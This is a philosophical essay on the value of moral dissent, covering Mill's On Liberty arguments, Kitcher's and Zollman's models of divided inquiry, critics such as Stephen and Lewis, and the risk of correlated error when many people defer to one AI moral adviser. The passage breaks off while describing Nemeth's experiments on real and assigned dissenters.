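# Mill, Kitcher and Zollman on the value of moral dissent

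## What does it mean to say that moral dissent helps a society find the truth?

Moral dissent means holding, voicing or acting on a moral view that most of one's community rejects. Socrates is the usual example. An Athenian court convicted him of impiety and of corrupting the young, and the city put him to death, but later ages honoured him as a founder of ethics. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the judges were probably sincere, and that sincere and respectable people make this kind of mistake in every age. He concluded that a society loses truth when it silences its dissenters. The philosophers of science Kitcher and Zollman later reached a related conclusion using formal models. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) and Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* show how a group of inquirers can do better when some members keep working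 on an idea that looks less promising than its rival.

Some writers use the word "dissent" more narrowly. In *Epistemic Arrogance and the Value of Political Dissent*, Lynch counts only public acts that aim to change beliefs or policy. In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, Dellsén doesn't require speech, since a scientist dissents simply by disagreeing with the consensus position. The wide definition suits the present subject because a person can be useful to a community without saying anything, by living or working in a way that the others would not. Dissent does need a prevailing view, however. Dellsén points out that once enough people disagree, there is no longer a consensus to dissent from.

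People value dissent for several reasons, and only some of them concern truth. Dissent has epistemic value when it helps people find, keep or understand the truth. If a government banned a pamphlet on astrology, it would be hard to name a truth that the public lost, but many people would still object that the state had no business deciding what adults may write and read. Their objection rests on autonomy and respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes defences of this sort, including the views that the state must always justify its decisions in a way that respects citizens' autonomy and that democracy depends on legal protection for speech. Concern for civil peace is also separate from concern for truth. A ruler may tolerate heretics because persecution starts riots, or persecute them because heresy does, without asking whether the heretics know something.

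Mill's case for free discussion in the second chapter of *On Liberty* is "primarily epistemic in nature", according to *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, and a defence of free speech in today's broader sense has to come from somewhere else. So even if dissent taught a society nothing on some question, the dissenters might still have every right to speak. Conversely, a view can be well worth hearing and still do real damage to the peace.

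Lynch distinguishes two kinds of epistemic value. Something can have epistemic value because of its results, such as more knowledge or more justified beliefs, or because it helps make people more responsible thinkers. The arguments of Mill, Kitcher and Zollman are mainly about results, so they are conditional. They show that dissent can have epistemic value, but whether it does depends largely on conditions in the society.

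All this assumes that a society can be mistaken about morality and can discover its mistakes. Philosophers disagree about what moral truth is, and some deny that it exists. But most people speak as though a society can get morality wrong. When they say that earlier generations were mistaken about slavery, they do not mean only that tastes have changed.

### What a dissenter can supply

Suppose nearly every parent in a town smacks disobedient children and thinks it right. One couple refuses, and tells the neighbours why.

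If the couple are right, the town can learn a truth from them that the majority lacks. Lynch gives a harder case, in which a black woman accurately reports racist incidents but her white acquaintances keep telling her that she exaggerates. Knowledge of this kind is spread unevenly across a society, and if she gives in, the people who lack it have no easy way to get it.

Or the couple may be wrong, and the town's practice defensible. Their neighbours then have to answer them, and in doing so may find that some of their own reasons hold up and that others were only habit. Dissent tests the majority's view in this way only if people listen. Lynch describes a colleague who never interrupts over coffee and replies civilly to each point, but is only waiting for his turn to speak. Even the best objection would not test his view. The public must also be able to recognise bad objections, because otherwise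 these may win converts.

Whatever the merits of their argument, the couple are bringing up children without smacking them, and the town can see how those children get on. This adds variety to what people try, and the couple could supply it without ever explaining themselves. How much the comparison shows depends on why smacking might be wrong. Watching the children is relevant if smacking is wrong because it makes children fearful or violent. But if it is wrong because nobody may strike a person who cannot strike back, children could turn out well with or without smacking and the question would still be open.

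### Opinion and practice, belief and pursuit

People can hold different opinions and still all act the same way. Suppose two colleagues who drive to work together disagree about which road is quicker, but take the main road every morning because the one who prefers it owns the car. After a year they know nothing more about the back road than they did at the start. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) are mostly interested in diversity of practice, meaning the variation in scientists' activities that lets them explore more of the possibilities. They also care about diversity of opinion because people tend to act on what they think, so scientists who all believe the same theory will usually run the same tests. In moral life, however, people often don't act on their opinions, and a society may be full of people who doubt a custom but still follow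 it.

A second distinction is between believing a view, which is thinking it true, and pursuing it, which is working on it or trying it out. Suppose a couple have lost their keys, and both think the keys are probably in the kitchen. One searches the kitchen, so the other looks in the car, though she still thinks the kitchen is likelier. If she lived alone, she would start with the kitchen. Searching the car makes sense only because somebody is already searching the kitchen. Kitcher makes the same observation about scientists. A scientist who wants the truth for herself seems to have every reason to work on the theory she thinks likeliest. Working on an inferior one begins to look rational only once she sees herself as part of a community with a common goal.

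So a person can dissent through her actions while sharing everybody else's beliefs. A parent in the town, for example, might believe that smacking is probably right and still give it up for a year to see what happens.

Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of about 0.8 that a shop is open will walk there if it is nearby, but will phone first if it is an hour away. Small differences in credence can produce large differences in practice. Two doctors with credences of 0.49 and 0.51 that a new drug is better than the old one nearly agree, but if each prescribes the drug she thinks is better, they prescribe different drugs, and their patients' results will show which doctor was right. If the more hopeful doctor became slightly less confident, both would prescribe the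 old drug and nobody would be trying the new one.

### Good reasoners in a bad group

A society of careful reasoners can still reason badly as a group. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman describes a game from economics in which this happens. A bag contains red and blue marbles, and the players have to say which colour is more common. Each player in turn draws three marbles in private and announces a guess. The others hear the guess but never see the marbles.

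Suppose that most of the marbles are blue. By bad luck the first player draws two red and one blue, and reasonably says "red". The second draws two blue and one red. Her own marbles suggest blue, but she can work out that the first player drew at least two reds. Their six marbles together are therefore either evenly split or mostly red, so she says "red" too. The third player also draws two blue and one red, but says "red" because the first two did. The guesses now carry almost no information, since any later player who draws two blue and one red will also say "red". The group is unanimous and wrong even though nobody has reasoned badly, and the players would see that blue was the better guess if they showed one another their marbles.

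Experimenters have run this game with paid volunteers, and Zollman reports that groups waste information largely as the theory predicts. Individuals do not always behave as it predicts. Some ignore earlier guesses and announce what their own marbles suggest, which gives later players new information. Such a player is a dissenter in the simplest sense, and she may well be lowering her own chance of a prize. Zollman declines to call her irrational, since she may be acting for the benefit of the others, although no experiment has confirmed that she is.

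Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis*, give this name to the general idea that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational groups. They treat the thesis as a family of claims, some true and some false, depending on how one measures the quality of a person's or a group's reasoning. The claim about irrational individuals needs more caution, because Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt that it explains much in the real world. They describe the marble game as a problem of cooperation, in which players can help one another find the truth or fail to. On their account, the player who breaks the run need not be a bad reasoner who is useful by luck.

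### Three arguments from two subjects

Mill claims that silencing an opinion robs the whole human race, those who reject the opinion even more than those who hold it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct their error. If it is wrong, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged by error.

Kitcher claims that a scientific community often does best when its members divide themselves between rival theories or methods, even if they all agree about which is more likely to succeed. If everyone follows the better-supported theory, as a rational individual apparently should, nobody is left to discover that the other one had merit.

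Zollman simulated communities whose members try out options, observe the results and share them. Groups whose members saw fewer of one another's results were more likely to settle on the better option, but they took longer. In these groups, a run of misleading results reached only some members, so they did not all abandon an option that deserved more trials.

Mill's argument is chiefly about opinions, and about what critics can teach a majority or force it to think through. Kitcher's and Zollman's arguments are about practice, meaning who works on what and for how long. Mill is concerned with laws or a hostile public that stop people from speaking. In the communities Kitcher and Zollman describe, dissent disappears without anyone being silenced, because each member sensibly follows the evidence. A guarantee of free speech would not bring it back.

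Mill also wrote about different subjects, namely morals, religion and politics. He deliberately chose the cases he thought least favourable to him, belief in God and the accepted doctrines of morality. Kitcher wrote about chemists and geologists, and Zollman's leading example is a group of medical researchers choosing between treatments. Those researchers can see whether patients recover, so one who has been trying the wrong treatment can in time find that out. Kitcher's and Zollman's models assume that evidence of this kind is available, and it is far from obvious that there is such plain evidence on moral questions.

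### One adviser for everyone

An AI moral adviser is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss purpose-built assistants that would collect the relevant facts, warn users about their biases and advise them when they are stuck. A general-purpose chatbot also acts as a moral adviser when someone asks it whether to report a friend's tax fraud.

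Landes and colleagues use an example about rain to distinguish two ways of learning from an adviser. Rahij notices that it has begun to rain. He can tell Sonja, who will take his word for it, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. Taking his word is deference. In moral matters, to defer is to adopt a view because an adviser holds it, without being moved by the reasons for it. Deference is often sensible, and people would know very little history or physics without it. Landes and colleagues worry about moral deference because the person who defers gets an answer without gaining any understanding, and may lose the skill of working out moral questions. They would prefer advisers that ask their users questions, as Socrates did.

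Their worry is about individuals, and it would arise even if everyone had a different adviser. Another problem arises when most people consult the same AI system, or several that answer alike, on moral questions. Suppose that all the parents in the town ask it about smacking, and it wrongly approves. The couple who would have refused to smack their children ask it too, and defer. Nobody has silenced them, but the town has lost the true view they would have held and the objection they would have raised, and it has no children who were raised without smacking. The parents have made a correlated error, a mistake that many people make together because they rely on the same source. Zollman discusses an economists' model with a similar weakness, in which a few people whom everyone can observe may mislead the whole population after a run of bad luck.

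People deferred to common authorities long before computers existed. Mill complained that most people trust the infallibility of "the world", by which each of them means his own party, sect, church or class, and that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. But there were many such worlds, and each had neighbours who thought it mistaken. If London and Peking consulted the same adviser, even that source of disagreement could disappear.

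On the other hand, the adviser might be right more often than the people who consult it, so the town would make fewer mistakes to begin with. It might also give any parent who asked a clearer case against smacking than the couple could. A society with such an adviser could have better access to objections than Mill's England did, but too few people would act on them unless some parents listened to the adviser and then went against its advice.

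## Why did Mill think that silencing an opinion costs a society the truth?

When *On Liberty* came out in 1859, Mill thought English governments had nearly given up trying to control what people said, except in a panic or when the public wanted someone silenced. So in the second chapter, "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion", he is mostly concerned with the public. He imagines a government that agrees entirely with its people and never coerces anyone without their approval. He argues that even this government has no right to silence an opinion, because the people have no such right themselves. If all of mankind but one agreed, they would be no more justified in silencing him than he would be in silencing them.

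Silencing a dissenter would injure him, but Mill objects that everyone else would lose something too, including people not yet born, whether the opinion is true or false. He later adds a third case, which he thinks is more common than either, in which the silenced opinion and the accepted one each contain part of the truth. For Mill, then, proving that an opinion is false is not enough to justify silencing it.

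At the end of the chapter Mill sums up his case in four grounds:

1. The silenced opinion may be true. To deny this is to assume that we are infallible.
2. Even if the silenced opinion is an error, it may contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks, and very commonly it does.
3. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it, unless others vigorously contest it.
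4. Without such a contest the meaning of the opinion may fade too, until people repeat the words and the words no longer affect how they live.

On Mill's first two grounds, silencing an opinion keeps a society from learning new truths. The last two grounds concern true beliefs that people hold without debate, and raise a separate question.

### The infallibility argument

"All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," Mill writes. This sounds like an exaggeration, because people who ban books seldom claim that they cannot make mistakes. But Mill does not mean that feeling sure of something is an assumption of infallibility. A person assumes infallibility when he decides a question for other people without allowing them to hear the other side. The argument can be set out in five steps:

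1. Anybody can be mistaken about a disputed opinion, however sure he is and however many people agree with him.
2. Someone who can be mistaken has good reason to rely on an opinion only if other people are free to try to refute it and have not succeeded.
3. A person who silences an opinion because he thinks it false takes away that freedom. He then no longer has good reason to rely on his view that it is false.
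4. Nobody may decide a question for others, and keep the arguments from them, without good reason to rely on his own answer.
5. So nobody who can be mistaken may silence an opinion because he thinks it false. Only an infallible person could do so, since he would have no need of the test.

Mill's argument depends mostly on step 2. Without it, he would have only the simpler argument that we are sometimes wrong and may therefore suppress a truth by accident. C. L. Ten separates the two arguments in a chapter on Mill and free expression reproduced on the Victorian Web. The simpler one is about the harm of losing true beliefs, whereas the infallibility argument is about whether the censor is entitled to his belief at all, and it applies even when he is right.

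The difference matters when a censor has a good record. If he is right ninety-nine times in a hundred and the opinions he bans are dangerous, he could admit that he will occasionally suppress a truth and say that the benefit outweighs the harm, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug that harms a few patients. The simpler argument gives him no decisive reason to stop. The infallibility argument casts doubt on whether he knows his record, because, unlike a doctor who can count the patients harmed, he has silenced the people most likely to point out his mistakes.

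### Acting on opinions that may be wrong

Mill expected someone to object that his argument would also rule out taxes and wars. Governments impose taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, and nobody concludes that they should never do either. The objector would ask why a government that honestly believes a doctrine is ruining its people should hesitate more to ban it than to raise a tax.

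Mill sees a great difference between presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, though everyone has had the chance, and presuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. If a government imposes a bad tax but leaves people free to criticize it, critics may be able to point to the shops it has closed in a few years. If the government also forbids criticism of the tax, it loses its best means of finding out that the tax was a mistake. People can therefore act with confidence on opinions that may be wrong, provided they leave others free to contest them. Mill thinks that someone who has sought out and answered the objections to his view has a right to trust his own judgment above that of a crowd that has not done so.

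This reply depends on Mill's view of how people correct their mistakes. He thinks that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and that the hundredth is only better by comparison. People still do reasonably well on the whole because they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need both, since the meaning of most facts is not obvious and somebody has to argue about what an experience shows.

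Mill gives the example of Newton's physics, arguing that people could not have felt so sure of it if nobody had been permitted to question it. Few of his readers could have checked Newton's calculations, but they knew that anyone who found an error was free to announce it. That freedom justified their trust, and it also allowed later scientists to correct Newton. In the year *On Liberty* appeared, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Albert Einstein accounted for the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges, but physicists now know where those laws fail.

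A puzzle devised by the philosopher Saul Kripke challenges step 2. If someone knows that a claim is true, she also knows that any evidence against it is misleading. So it seems she may ignore such evidence, and even suppress it if other people would find it tempting. The usual answer is that knowledge can be lost. A woman may know, from everything she has seen, that her accountant is honest, but she may stop knowing it when the bank sends her a strange statement. She cannot use what she knew yesterday as a reason to throw the statement away unopened. Mill's argument also lets her ignore what she thinks is not worth her time. It allows a busy physicist to leave letters that claim to disprove relativity unread, but not to stop her colleagues from receiving them.

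### Sincere persecutors

The historical cases support step 1. Socrates' judges were probably sincere, and Mill says the same of the men who put Jesus to death as a blasphemer. Mill thinks the high priest who tore his clothes at Jesus' words was as honestly horrified as any respectable churchgoer would be by blasphemy in 1859, and that most of the people who now shudder at his conduct would have done the same in his place. Some Christians imagine that the men who stoned the first martyrs must have been worse than themselves, and Mill reminds them that Saint Paul was one of those men.

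Mill uses the example of Marcus Aurelius to argue that even good rulers should not be trusted with the power to suppress opinions. He considered the Roman emperor just and tender-hearted, and his writings the highest ethical work of the ancient world. Marcus believed that reverence for the gods kept a failing society from breaking apart. Christianity openly aimed to end that reverence, and he found its story of a crucified God incredible, so he thought it his duty to suppress the religion. Historians disagree about how much of the persecution under his rule he ordered himself. In Mill's view, Marcus had every justification that a Christian government could later offer for punishing atheists. Mill concludes that anyone who approves of such punishment should ask whether he is wiser and better than Marcus.

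In all three cases, Mill's readers already agreed that the persecutors were wrong. He does not count the times governments suppressed false and harmful doctrines, so the cases cannot show how often suppression destroys a truth. They do show that sincerity, learning and good character do little to prevent this mistake. They also show that the mistake is easiest to make when an opinion looks wicked, because decent people then feel obliged to suppress it.

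### Silencing for the sake of peace

A censor might silence an opinion because he thinks society would suffer without the opposite belief, whether or not that belief is true. Mill gives two replies. First, whether a belief is useful is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as whether it is true, so a censor who forbids discussion of that question is still assuming he is infallible, this time about the belief's usefulness. Second, nobody can settle whether a belief is useful without considering whether it is true, because its truth is part of its usefulness.

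Ten's chapter on the Victorian Web gives an example that neither of Mill's replies fully answers. Suppose that in a city on the edge of violence, the authorities stop a speaker from declaring that all members of some race are incurably stupid, because his words will start a riot. Everyone may still be free to dispute whether a riot is likely, which satisfies Mill's first reply. His second does not help, because the riot may break out whether or not the insult is true. Ten concludes that Mill goes too far in insisting that the authorities must first allow people to debate the insult itself.

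James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and later a judge, had made a broader objection in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), where he denied that silencing an opinion always involves an assumption of infallibility. A law might punish a man for spreading a true story about a respectable neighbour's youthful vices. Henry VIII and Elizabeth I restrained both Catholics and Puritans because they feared a civil war, and could do so without claiming to know whose theology was right. Stephen added that there are good reasons not to make it a crime to deny that London Bridge exists, but that the danger of claiming infallibility is not one of them. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), he valued liberty for what it did for society and rejected any simple rule about which liberties to protect.

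London Bridge is the easiest of these examples to answer. People are certain that it exists because anyone may go and look, and doubters are free to report what they find, so the certainty has been open to refutation, as step 2 requires. The story about the neighbour probably falls outside Mill's subject, since he was defending discussion of morals, religion, politics and the like, and Ten does not think the defence extends to gossip about private lives.

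The Tudor example is a real exception. A ruler who bans a controversy to prevent a war must rely on her judgment that war is likely, but she can leave people free to dispute that judgment. Mill allows speech to be restricted in such circumstances. He holds that a man may publish the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but may be punished for delivering it to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house. Such restrictions limit when and where people may express an opinion, but anyone can still read it. Ten thinks Mill should require the harm to be immediate. When harm is years away, there is time to argue against the opinion, and almost any new idea can be made to look dangerous in the long run.

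Elizabeth's restrictions lasted for years and covered far more than angry crowds, so Mill's rule would condemn them. But the reason cannot always be that she thought herself infallible. If either the Catholics or the Puritans had a truth that England needed, her peace lost the country some of its chance to learn it, whatever she assumed about herself. That loss has to be weighed against the harm of a war. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar verdict on the wider dispute in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*. He was unimpressed by much of the book but thought that Stephen had found the right arguments against Mill, who had tried to draw absolute practical rules from a utilitarian method that could not supply them.

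### An inquisitor does the sums

In "Mill and Milquetoast" (1989), David Lewis asked whether a utilitarian defence of toleration could give an inquisitor any reason to stop persecuting heretics. The inquisitor believes that heresy leads to eternal damnation. He can accept that free discussion sharpens minds and uncovers truths, and still think these benefits tiny beside the loss of souls. Even if he thinks there is only one chance in a hundred that a preacher's converts will suffer for ever, no benefit in this life seems large enough to justify letting the preacher continue.

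The best reply on Mill's behalf is that the inquisitor overlooks the possibility that the heretic is right about God, in which case the inquisitor is sending people to hell by keeping them in the wrong church. Since the stakes are eternal on both sides, they no longer favour suppression, and the choice depends on which church is more likely to be right. An inquisitor who silences heretics loses much of the evidence about that. He could avoid this problem by giving the heretic no chance of being right, but Mill accuses him of assuming this certainty.

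A censor could reply that the churches have argued the matter for centuries, that his side won, and that he may now close the debate. Mill would say that the debate must stay open because someone may yet produce a better argument. But the support an opinion gained from past debate weakens only gradually after a government ends the debate, as new objections arise that nobody is allowed to state. So Mill's argument that censors assume their own infallibility is weakest against a censor who has just listened carefully to the other side, and it grows stronger the longer he goes without listening.

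Lewis instead suggested that toleration can be understood as a kind of treaty, in which people who would like to suppress one another hold back because none can be sure of winning. An inquisitor could accept the treaty without admitting any doubt about hell. But it would protect dissent for the sake of peace, and he would have reason to break it once he was strong enough.

### Does truth win an open contest?

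Dr Johnson held that persecution does truth no harm because truth always survives it. Mill thinks this view is ungenerous to the people who discover new truths, since it treats their martyrdom as the normal state of things. He compares them to citizens of ancient Locri, where anyone who proposed a new law had to stand with a noose round his neck, to be tightened if the assembly rejected it. He also thinks Johnson's claim is plainly false. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Even after Luther, they rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. He thinks Christianity survived in the Roman Empire only because the persecutions were short and far apart.

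Mill lists the Vaudois, or Waldensians, among the defeated movements, but they survived in the Alps and still have churches in Italy. His general point does not depend on their case. He argues that truth has no inherent power to prevail over "the dungeon and the stake", since people are often as zealous for error as for truth. Its one advantage is that later generations may keep rediscovering it until it escapes persecution for long enough to survive, which may take centuries.

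Mill's defence of toleration therefore differs from John Locke's. In 1689 Locke had argued that punishment can change what people do but not what they believe. Ten objects on the Victorian Web that, as Pascal pointed out, people who act as though they believe something may come to believe it, and that modern propaganda can change minds too. This objection does not apply to Mill, who fears persecution because he thinks it works.

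Truth may lose in a free discussion, just as it can lose to persecution. In "Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas" (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox argued that economic theory does not support the popular belief that a free market in ideas leads to truth. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, competitive markets are efficient at giving buyers what they are willing to pay for, but it does not follow that the goods will be of high quality. If many people prefer exciting stories to accurate ones, competition will supply the exciting stories. Some restrictions may even leave people better informed, such as a law that forbids a company to advertise that its pills cure cancer.

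Mill is more pessimistic about free discussion than many people who compare it to a market, a comparison he never makes. He admits that it often makes sectarians worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. The benefit goes to calmer bystanders who listen to both sides, and he says that few people can judge well between two sides when only one has an advocate. The infallibility argument does not require that true opinions prevail. Step 2 makes freedom to object only a necessary condition of having good reason to rely on an opinion, so people could hear every objection and still choose badly.

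This reply creates a problem for Mill, however, because he also says that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". If they had no tendency to do so, a society would gain little from hearing a dissenter who was right. Goldman and Cox give good reason to think that this tendency depends on what people want to hear and how well they can judge it. The false advertisement is a less serious problem for Mill, because the company can still challenge the ban in court or publish a trial showing that the pills work, so the question stays open. When authorities ban a moral doctrine, there is usually no similar way to find out that they were wrong.

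### Opinions that are half right

Mill's infallibility argument covers the case where the dissenter is right and the majority wrong, but he thinks that more often each has part of the truth. On subjects that people cannot settle by observation, popular opinions are often partly true, but exaggerated and separated from other truths that ought to limit them. Heretical opinions tend to be these neglected truths, which their supporters then treat as the whole truth. Even progress, he says, mostly replaces one partial truth with another that is more needed at the time.

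Mill's example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the eighteenth century nearly all educated people admired modern science, literature and civilisation, and took for granted that they were better than the ancients. Rousseau told them that civilisation had made people worse. Mill says that the common opinion was nearer to the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error. But Rousseau had noticed things that the admirers of civilisation had missed, above all the worth of a simple life and the damage that artificial society does to character, and these ideas stayed with people after his exaggerations had faded. Mill thought that his contemporaries still needed to hear them, though through deeds more than words, because words on the subject had nearly lost their power. This call for deeds connects his defence of discussion with his defence of "experiments in living", his phrase for trying out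 a way of life so that people can judge it from practice.

Mill applies the same reasoning to Christian morality, which many of his readers took to be complete. He argues that the New Testament assumes an older morality and corrects it at particular points, and that the Church built up the rest over the following centuries. He finds the result too passive, because it emphasizes avoiding evil more than pursuing good and includes very little about duty to the public. Modern Europeans got their understanding of public duty from Greece and Rome. So a Christian who wanted the whole truth about morality would need to learn some of it from people who had rejected his religion.

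This argument asks for much less self-doubt than the infallibility argument, so it can persuade people whom that argument does not. Someone may be rightly confident that a dissenter is wrong on the whole and still lose something by silencing her, as an admirer of science would have done by silencing Rousseau. But the argument rests on a claim about how often errors contain truth, which Mill supports with examples. He can say that dissenters probably have something worth hearing, but some opinions, such as the view that slavery is good for slaves, may contain no truth that the majority lacks. The case for letting someone express such an opinion would then have to rest on the infallibility argument, or on what people gain by answering him.

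The same people also need to hear both half-truths, and a legal right to speak does not ensure that they will. If Rousseau's admirers had read only Rousseau and everyone else had read only his opponents, each group would have kept its own half. Mill calls the "quiet suppression" of half the truth a greater evil than violent conflict between its parts, because there is hope as long as people have to listen to both sides.

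### Neighbours as well as magistrates

Mill's England still had laws against irreligious opinions. In 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced Thomas Pooley to twenty-one months in prison for speaking offensive words about Christianity and writing them on a gate, though the Crown pardoned him that December. But Mill thought such laws did harm mainly by strengthening the social stigma that kept people quiet. That stigma can ruin anyone who depends on the goodwill of others for a living, and he says that men might as well be in prison as unable to earn their bread.

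Social intolerance kills no one, but it leads people to hide their opinions, which survive in small circles without ever changing the wider society. Mill points out that this also protects bad heresies, since opinions that could not survive open discussion never face it. He thinks intolerance does the most damage to people who are not heretics, but who stop following a line of thought when they see that it might lead to a shocking conclusion.

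Stephen disagreed with Mill about morality itself. According to Liberty Fund, he held that morality consists largely of people's aversion to certain kinds of conduct, and that fear of their neighbours' disapproval restrains people far more often than the criminal law does. If he was right, a society that stopped putting pressure on moral dissenters would weaken its own morality.

Mill leaves people free to disapprove of dissenters. He says a dissenter with a secure income should be able to bear being ill thought of without great heroism. He accepts that public opinion may condemn a speaker who is dishonest, malicious or intolerant, provided that it judges both sides by the same standard and does not infer these faults from the opinion itself. He objects mainly to dissenters losing their livelihoods. However, disapproval and loss of livelihood are hard to separate. Each customer who stops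 buying from an atheist baker is free to shop elsewhere, but if they all do it, he will go out of business, and the other atheists in the town will learn to keep quiet.

### How much dissent does Mill ask for?

Step 2 of the infallibility argument requires that people be free to challenge an opinion, but not that anyone actually do so. Mill says that if nobody accepts the invitation to prove a belief unfounded, or if someone tries and fails, we have done the best the present state of human reason allows. By this standard, a society where everyone held the same moral view could have good reason to rely on it, so long as anyone who came to doubt it could say so and keep his job. Mill even expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved.

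The argument from half-truths requires more, because somebody has to assert the neglected part of the truth and others have to listen. Mill says that where two opinions on a great practical question both have some merit, people should encourage the one that is in the minority at the time, though he does not say how large the minority should be. Even when an important truth has no opponents, he writes, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find. This exercise is meant to help people understand the subject properly, and each person can do it alone. Mill does not ask how a community should divide its members between rival views.

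## Why keep arguing about a moral truth that is already established?

Almost everyone now thinks that slavery is wrong, and few people have ever met anyone who would defend it. Mill's infallibility argument gives no reason to regret this so long as a defender of slavery would be free to speak, but his third and fourth grounds do. In these, Mill assumes that the accepted opinion is true and argues that people still lose something when nobody contests it. Unless they discuss it "fully, frequently, and fearlessly", he says, they will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

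### Reasons on both sides

Mill discusses people who accept a true doctrine without any doubt but could not answer even a weak objection to it. Few societies can prevent discussion altogether, and when these people meet an objection, their belief tends to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument". For example, a young man who thinks stealing is wrong only because his parents told him so may change his mind when a friend tells him that property is an invention of the rich.

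Mill then supposes that nothing could shake the belief. He still denies that the believer knows the truth, and calls the belief one more superstition that happens to be correct.

One might reply that schools could teach people the reasons along with the doctrine. Pupils can understand a theorem in geometry by working through its proof, even if they have never heard anyone deny it. Mill agrees about geometry, where all the argument is on one side. But he thinks that wherever people can reasonably differ, the truth depends on weighing one set of reasons against another. Even in science there is usually a rival explanation, such as the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and people do not understand the grounds for their own view until they know why the rival fails. In morals, religion and politics, he says, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion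 consists in explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one.

A juror who has heard only the prosecution is in this position. She knows that a witness saw the accused near the house and that the police found the stolen watch in his pocket. These may be excellent reasons to convict him, but she cannot tell how good they are until she hears whether he has an innocent explanation. Even if he is guilty, she does not yet have good grounds for thinking so.

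Mill may have conceded too much about geometry. About thirty years before *On Liberty*, the Russian mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry that rejects Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Students can learn Euclid's theorems without hearing of Lobachevsky's geometry, but those who know about it better understand which theorems depend on that assumption.

Someone might accept all this and still say that only experts need to hear the objections, while everyone else learns the obvious reasons and trusts the experts for the rest. Mill replies that experts cannot answer objections that nobody may state, and that the public cannot know whether an answer is satisfactory unless objectors are free to dispute it. He describes how the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books to refute them, while lay people needed special permission, which was hard to get. Mill's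 reply is a good argument against banning the books, but it does not show that everybody has to read them. A busy person might reasonably leave that to others.

### Doctrines that people repeat but do not live by

Mill's fourth ground is that people who stop debating a doctrine lose its meaning as well as its reasons. His main example is the Christians of his own day. He says they sincerely believed that the poor are blessed, that they should not judge others, and that they should give their coat to anyone who took their cloak, but hardly one in a thousand consulted these maxims when deciding how to act. They followed the custom of their country, class or church, and kept the maxims for use against opponents. Anyone who reminded them how much the maxims required would only have made himself unpopular.

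*Why should we listen to, and encourage, dissent?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on Mill, adds the example of the Nicene Creed. Worshippers may recite for years that Jesus is "consubstantial" with the Father without asking what that means.

By contrast, Mill says, the early Christians felt the full force of their creed because they had to fight for it. Once a doctrine is generally accepted or stops spreading, most of its believers have inherited it, and teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post". He thinks believers are most attached to the doctrines peculiar to their own sect partly because outsiders challenge those doctrines more often.

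The comparison with the early Christians is weak evidence, because debate was not the only thing that had changed. Early Christians had chosen their religion, sometimes at great risk, and people who did not mean to live by it had little reason to join. Most Victorians were born into theirs. The maxims are also demanding, and a man may understand that he should give away his coat but prefer to keep it. Agreement that slavery is wrong has not stopped that belief from affecting what people do and what laws they will accept. Mill's point about sects is better evidence, since the same believers hold both the doctrines that distinguish their sect and those it shares with others, although he admits that people have other reasons to hold on to the distinctive ones.

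Mill also admits that people cannot fully understand some truths through argument alone. They may repeat a proverb all their lives and understand it only after a misfortune it could have helped them avoid. He thinks they would have understood more of it beforehand if they had heard people who did understand it argue for and against it.

### When the opponents run out

Mill denies that some people must remain in error so that others can grasp a truth by arguing with them. He says that one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that nobody contests any longer. When a truth wins universal acceptance, the end of debate about it is "no trifling drawback", but the benefit is greater. He therefore wants teachers to find a substitute for real opponents that would press the difficulties on a pupil as hard as someone eager to convert him.

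Mill thought that earlier ages had been better at testing whether people understood the opinions they accepted. Socrates questioned people who had picked up common opinions until they saw that they did not understand them. Medieval students had to take part in formal disputations, which required them to know the opposing view as well as their own, although both sides took their premises from authority. Mill found nothing in the education of his own time that replaced either practice.

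Mill also makes it hard for anyone to stand in for a real opponent. He thinks a person has not properly encountered opposing arguments if he hears them only from his own teachers, in their words and with their refutations attached. He must hear them from people "who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". Yet where no such people exist, Mill settles for an imaginary devil's advocate. The original devil's advocate was a Catholic official who, from 1587, had to argue against each proposed saint, whatever his own opinion of the candidate. If an argument loses much of its force when the speaker does not believe it, such an advocate would be a poor replacement for a real opponent.

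### Real and assigned dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth had chosen a case in which people favoured a low sum, and every participant began below $150,000.

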